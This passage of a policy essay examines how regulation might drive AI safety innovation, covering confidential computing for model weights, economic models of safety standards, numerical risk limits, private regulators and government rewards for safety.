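Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls the computer at that moment could copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. The AI chip and the computer around it produce a digital fingerprint of their software and sign it with secret keys built into the hardware.
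3. The server releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches approved software.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the operating system and the data centre's staff cannot read.

An intruder who alters the software to copy the weights also alters the fingerprint, so the server withholds the key. The method does not help if the approved software has a flaw, and it is vulnerable to people who can physically reach the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could defeat the protection on current Intel and AMD processors and undermine Nvidia's. *AI Security Priorities* therefore calls for stronger hardware designed specifically to protect weights.

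Nvidia announced its first AI chip with confidential computing in 2022, three years before the Code. The feature was aimed largely at customers such as hospitals and banks, which wanted to process sensitive data on rented computers. AI developers became interested too, and in May 2024 OpenAI publicly called for confidential computing on AI chips. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step, but they did not yet consider it ready for production.

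The order of events suggests that ordinary customers paid for most of the early development and that fear of theft then added to demand. Privacy laws may have contributed by making hospitals and banks more cautious, but AI security law came too late to have prompted the invention. The Code could still speed up adoption.

Fear of theft has also led to more ambitious work. In 2026 Anthropic started two "moonshot" security projects, one on provable inference and the other a mock-up of a highly secure research environment. In May it postponed the first phase from that month to September so that staff could focus on more routine improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October Anthropic had built a prototype, was using it to measure how much extreme security would slow its staff, and planned to run some models in isolated environments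 soon.

No law required these projects, so companies sometimes attempt security innovation voluntarily. But Anthropic could postpone the deadline by itself, because its security goals are "no hard commitments", as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. By contrast, carmakers that wanted more time in the 1970s had to persuade the Environmental Protection Agency or Congress.

### Who bears the loss

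The obvious argument against a mandate is that developers already want to protect their weights, which are among the most valuable things they own. But they bear only part of the loss if someone steals them. Let *d* be the amount by which a security measure cuts the yearly chance of theft, *V* the developer's loss from a theft, *H* everyone else's loss and *K* the yearly cost of the measure. The developer gains from the measure if

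*d* × *V* > *K*,

while society gains if

*d* × (*V* + *H*) > *K*.

Suppose a security measure costs $500 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 4 percent to 1 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, the measure saves the developer an expected $150 million a year, which is too little to justify the expense. If the theft would also do $50 billion of harm to others, the total expected saving is $1.65 billion a year, and the measure is well worth its cost to society.

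The size of *H* relative to *V* depends on the thief. A rival company that steals a model mainly takes customers from the developer, whereas a government or terrorist group that uses it for weapons or cyberattacks mainly harms other people. Without regulation, a developer should therefore defend well against commercial spies and criminals but less well against states. The evidence roughly fits this prediction. Anthropic's current security standard, which took effect in May 2025, before the Code existed, leaves out targeted attacks by states. Cost could explain the same pattern, since level 4 is much harder to reach than level 3.

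Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is better evidence that private incentives fall short. The policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 once models can replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons. For its own models at that point, the company promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones. The company explains that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This explanation is convenient for a company defending a lower standard for itself, but it closely resembles what the Du Pont manager wrote about car exhausts in 1962. A common rule would help here too, though not against competitors in countries without it.

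Even a binding rule might not be enough to achieve level 5. RAND expects developers will probably need help from national security agencies, which know how the most capable attackers work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to set out detailed requirements for data centres at this level. Some of the researchers behind RAND's levels have also proposed a national programme to reach level 5, in an essay published by the think tank IFP. If the government paid for part of the research, developers would have less reason to wait for one another to do it.

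## Models and proposals for AI safety rules

No law has yet clearly required AI developers to go beyond existing safety technology, so there is no record of how they would respond. Researchers have built mathematical models of AI companies that face a safety standard, and economists and lawyers have proposed rules that would reward better safety technology. The models help explain whom a standard should cover and how strict it can be. But the models do not include innovation, so the hope that a rule would improve safety technology still rests on precedents from other industries.

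### A weak standard can reduce safety

Many AI products pass through two companies. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe this as a game. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the companies agree on how to share their revenue. The developer then builds the model, and the specialist improves it. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

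Let *p*₀ and *s*₀ be the product's performance and safety when the developer has finished, *p*₁ and *s*₁ the levels when the specialist has finished, and *d* the developer's share of the revenue. In simplified form, the developer's profit is

*d*(*up*₁ + *vs*₁) − (*p*₀² + *s*₀² + 2*hp*₀*s*₀),

where *u* and *v* are what customers pay for performance and safety. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. If *h* is positive, working on safety makes performance more expensive, and if *h* is negative, it makes performance cheaper. The specialist receives the remaining share of the revenue and pays for its own improvements, *p*₁ − *p*₀ and *s*₁ − *s*₀, by the same kind of formula.

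A version with safety alone is enough to show how a standard can backfire. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. In hundreds of millions of dollars, their profits are

developer: ½*s*₁ − *s*₀²

specialist: ½*s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)².

Without a rule, each company adds safety until the cost of adding a little more equals its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.50.

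Now suppose the government requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.40. The product already exceeds that level, and the rule makes it less safe. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to reach 0.40 anyway. By stopping, the developer loses $5 million in revenue but saves about $6.3 million in costs, so it gains overall.

| Minimum safety level | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit ($ million) | Specialist's profit ($ million) |
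|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 0.40 for specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.00 for specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 41.4 | 0 |
| 0.50 for developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 12.5 | 31.3 |
| 0.50 for developer, 1.00 for specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

If the two companies split revenue equally, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak standard reduces safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. Safety then falls only as far as the required level.

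A strict standard for the specialist alone raises safety to 1.00 but takes away the specialist's entire profit. Standards for both companies achieve the same safety and leave both richer than they were without a rule. Each company would benefit if the other did more, but once a company has spent its own money, it can't rely on the other to keep a promise. The rule makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest could explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

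Profits can rise after a new rule even when nobody has invented anything. This looks like the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, but higher profits alone don't show that innovation repaid the cost of complying.

Laufer and colleagues also report that regulating both companies can improve performance, but this result comes from simulations, and their proof covers only safety and profits. In their illustrated example, performance stays the same. Judging from the formula, a gain seems most likely when *h* is negative, as it might be for training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. If *h* is positive, a binding safety standard lowers performance.

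The model treats safety as a single number that the regulator can measure exactly, so companies cannot game the tests. It also assumes that customers pay for safety. If they did not, companies in the model would provide none unless a rule required it, so a weak standard could not reduce safety. The backfiring effect is therefore a bigger concern for everyday reliability than for defences against bomb-makers, which few customers pay for.

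Companies in the model can buy more safety but cannot discover a cheaper way to provide it, though the formulas show what such a discovery would be worth. If a new method halved the developer's cost of safety, the developer's profit would rise by about $6.3 million with no rule, $5 million under the weak standard for the specialist, and $12.5 million under the standards for both companies. The standards for both double the reward for the invention compared with no rule, because the developer has to do more of the work that the invention makes cheaper. This is the reasoning behind the weak version of the hypothesis, and it holds as long as the regulator does not respond to the invention by tightening the standard.

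### When a strict standard drives companies out

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one developer that sells access to its model to several competing companies. One example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes causes an accident, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer and the agencies can both make accidents rarer by collecting more data for safety training. An agency's cost per sale is

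*a* + *b* / (*m* + *n*^*r*)^*t*,

where *m* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the developer's. The exponent *r* is below 1 because the developer's data are less relevant to any one agency. The exponent *t* determines how quickly accidents become rarer. If *t* is ½, an agency needs four times as much relevant data to halve the cost of accidents.

Each agency wants a certain total amount of relevant data, which depends on the costs of accidents and data. If the developer collects less, the agencies make up the difference. A required minimum below that total changes nothing, and a higher one makes the agencies collect more without leading the developer to collect less, so a weak standard cannot backfire. In Laufer and colleagues' model, by contrast, a specialist with no standard to meet adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer does.

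Which model is more realistic depends on whether customers can replace the developer's safety work. A travel agency can correct wrong answers about its own cancellation policy, but it would struggle to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so his result applies mainly to problems that customers can fix themselves.

A standard can also be too strict. The agencies use the chatbot only as long as it saves them more than they spend on accidents, data and access, and the developer's income comes from that surplus. A standard that uses up the surplus makes the agencies stop using the chatbot or drives the developer out of the market. Meyers and de Streel reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature, warning that a very weak rule can add costs without changing behaviour, while a very strict one can force companies out of the market.

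Tsoy also finds that the developer may spend less on safety than would be best even for the industry itself. The developer's safety work benefits every agency, but its fees recover only part of that benefit. A subsidy for the developer or a moderate standard could correct this.

Like Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly. In his model, developers can spend more money to get more data, but they cannot invent a training method that increases *t*. Leaving out invention makes strict standards look worse than they may be. A similar model of the 1970 Clean Air Act would have left out the catalytic converter and predicted that most new cars could not be sold.

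### Does the Porter hypothesis support AI regulation?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win a race for AI. He argues that leads in AI do not last and that racing without safeguards makes every country less secure. He also argues, citing the Porter hypothesis, that regulation need not slow development much.

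Abiri writes that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation". His footnote cites Cohen and Tubb, but they reviewed 103 publications on competitiveness and most likely found no significant effect. The number 58 matches the review by Zhang and colleagues, which found a positive effect on green innovation. Abiri appears to have given the size of one review and cited the other. He also writes that the Porter hypothesis "demonstrates" his point, which treats the hypothesis as evidence for itself.

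Meyers and de Streel make a smaller mistake in citing Zhang and colleagues in support of the strong version, because a positive effect on green innovation does not show that the innovation repaid its cost.

As early evidence on AI rules, Abiri presents a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors called clear regulation the main driver of market growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also cites a British scheme that lets financial companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Participants raised about 15 percent more funding, but the scheme makes existing rules easier to deal with, so it does not show what stricter rules would do.

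His evidence on American drug approvals is more useful. The median review took 26.6 months before a 1992 law charged drug companies fees to fund reviews, and about 9.9 months in the most recent period. A well-funded regulator with deadlines can evidently cause much less delay. In China, by contrast, a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

Abiri's conclusion does not depend on the Porter hypothesis, because a rule can be worth having even if it slows development. If rivals soon catch up, as he argues, a country also gains less by giving up safety for speed. But a short delay could also erase a short lead.

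### Rules that come too early

The drug figures measure delays to finished products, but Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, are more concerned about experiments that never happen. They argue that a strong early rule can commit an industry to the wrong technology, with nuclear power as their main example.

In the 1950s, researchers were working on dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules increasingly favoured those designs. Light water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Engineers are only now returning to some of the alternatives, such as molten salt reactors.

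This is good evidence against approving particular designs, but it provides little evidence for or against strict limits on results. The commission's policy worked like a technology standard, which Porter and van der Linde also opposed. Bryan and Teodoridis expect rules that set goals to work better than rules that prescribe methods.

Bryan and Teodoridis are more persuasive about how little regulators know. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was more than 100 pages long but did not mention large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models before they passed the Act, but a law adopted in 2021 would have missed these models. A badly chosen limit could also block a solution. Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align with users' intentions. If so, a cap on model size would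 make safety harder to achieve.

They generally prefer liability to restrictions in advance, which they would reserve for harms that are "specific, foreseeable, and preventable". AI help with biological weapons arguably meets that description, and liability is a weak deterrent against it.

### Numerical risk limits

A limit on risk itself would leave developers the most freedom to experiment. The law would set a maximum probability for a particular harm, and each developer would decide how to stay below it. A developer that found a cheaper safeguard would keep the savings, and one that found a more effective safeguard could release a model that its rivals could not.

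Airliner regulation is the closest precedent. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test this directly, since 95 percent confidence would require about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

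The main objection is that nobody can yet do this calculation for AI. Suppose a model has two filters that each miss 1 percent of attacks. One attack in 10,000 gets past both if the misses are independent, but one in 100 does if the same attacks fool both. Assumptions can fail in aviation too. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly correct errors by an automatic control system, and two crashes killed 346 people.

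Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept much of this objection in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They recommend that developers use risk limits to decide which abilities would make a model too dangerous, and then base their decisions mainly on tests of those abilities. Regulators could also start with a measurable quantity, such as the share of attacks that succeed.

A regulator that limits the share of attacks that succeed against a model could reward better measurement by applying the limit to the top of the estimated range. Suppose the limit is 1 percent. The model fails if tests show only that between 0.2 and 3 percent of attacks succeed, but it passes if a better test narrows the range to between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. The developer then has a reason to pay for the better test, provided the regulator checks that the developer estimated the range honestly.

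### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield propose a way to encourage innovation in regulation itself. Governments would set targets and license private companies to make sure that developers meet them. Every developer would have to hire one of these private regulators. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper and less disruptive ways to meet the targets, and the government could withdraw the licence of one that failed.

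A private regulator with a better test or monitoring tool would win customers, as Engelhard hoped to do with its catalysts. Private regulators could also ease the government's shortage of expertise, because private companies can pay specialists more.

Europe already uses a similar arrangement for medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay a private, government-authorised organisation to certify their products. However, they may choose a lenient certifier or deceive it. A French company, PIP, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certifier approved its quality system.

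The reply is that the government can judge private regulators by their results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests such supervision can work. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, paid these auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

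But random assignment also removes the competition for customers that Clark and Hadfield rely on. A government could restore some of it by assigning more developers to the private regulators whose findings proved most accurate. This would work best for common problems. If the target concerns a disaster that might happen once in a thousand years, the government could wait a very long time to learn which regulator was careless.

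### Rewards for safety

Rules can also reward safety instead of penalising danger. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compare the two approaches in a model of a technology race. A team that skips safety precautions works *s* times as fast but may suffer a disaster, with probability *q*, and lose everything it has gained. If the prize is large, teams tend to skip precautions even though they would be better off as a group if they all took them, when

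1 − 1/*s* < *q* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this range runs from about 33 to 78 percent. Below 33 percent, in the model, the faster approach is better for the group, so penalties can slow worthwhile progress. Han and colleagues find that rewards for safe teams avoid this problem.

That threshold is high because a disaster harms only the reckless team that causes it. If the model included harm to the public, far smaller risks would justify a penalty. The rewards also come from rival teams, which share staff or knowledge at some loss to themselves, so the result does not directly show what a government subsidy would do.

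In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes four rewards that governments could offer. He argues that these rewards are more realistic than mandates while American politics favours deregulation.

| Reward | How it would work | Precedent and reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for research | Developers pay less tax if they do safety research | Orphan Drug Act of 1983: hundreds of drugs for rare diseases |
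| Tax credit for buyers | Customers get back perhaps 10 percent of what they spend on certified AI | Tax breaks for energy-efficient products: foreign manufacturers redesigned products to qualify |
| Market guarantees | Safer developers get priority in government purchasing | Operation Warp Speed: federal support and purchasing power for COVID-19 vaccines |
| Prestige | About three organisations a year receive a presidential medal, and a public ranking tracks safety achievements | Baldrige quality award: estimated benefits of about 820 times the cost |

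The main objection to the research credit is that developers could relabel ordinary research as safety research. Arbel, who also wants audits, replies that developers already have every reason to invest in more capable models, so it would make no sense for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But a developer could claim the credit without any scheme, for work it was going to do anyway. The Orphan Drug Act was less exposed to this problem because regulators had to approve each drug before it could go on sale. The Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so its results cannot all be attributed to the tax credit.

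A tax credit for buyers would reach foreign developers too, since they would need certification to compete on price in the American market. Deciding what to certify is difficult. Arbel proposes starting with basic requirements and updating them once or twice a year. Frequent updates would make it harder to design a model around the test, but developers would be as tempted to try as European carmakers were. Customers who received a tax credit for a badly tested model would also have little reason to complain.

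Market guarantees have the same weakness if the government rewards something as vague as safety leadership. Vaccine makers had to show in clinical trials that their products worked. For AI, the government could similarly promise to buy the first model that stays below a set rate of successful attacks in tests by government experts.

Arbel also suggests that developers patent safety methods and license them to everyone on fair terms. Royalties would reward developers whose methods rivals can now copy for free, but they could slow the spread of methods that developers would have published anyway. Making the licences compulsory and the rates modest could limit this slowdown, and some developers might otherwise keep their methods secret.

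Arbel considers prestige harder to fake than a claim for a tax credit. That may be true of respect among researchers, but a public ranking depends on tests, and developers can train their models to do well on them. The evidence from the precedents is also weak. The agency that runs the Baldrige award commissioned the estimate of the award's benefits. Arbel also cites an American programme that recognises safe workplaces, where injury rates are about half the industry average. But workplaces generally need a good safety record to join, so recognition may not have caused the difference. Medals cost little, though, so governments risk little by trying them.

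Arbel models his proposal on Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design. Volvo gained a lasting reputation for safety, though no rule had required the belt. But putting seat belts in cars did not get most American drivers to wear them. Arbel expects his rewards to prepare the way for firmer AI rules, because courts could treat safety practices that leading developers have adopted as the standard of reasonable care.
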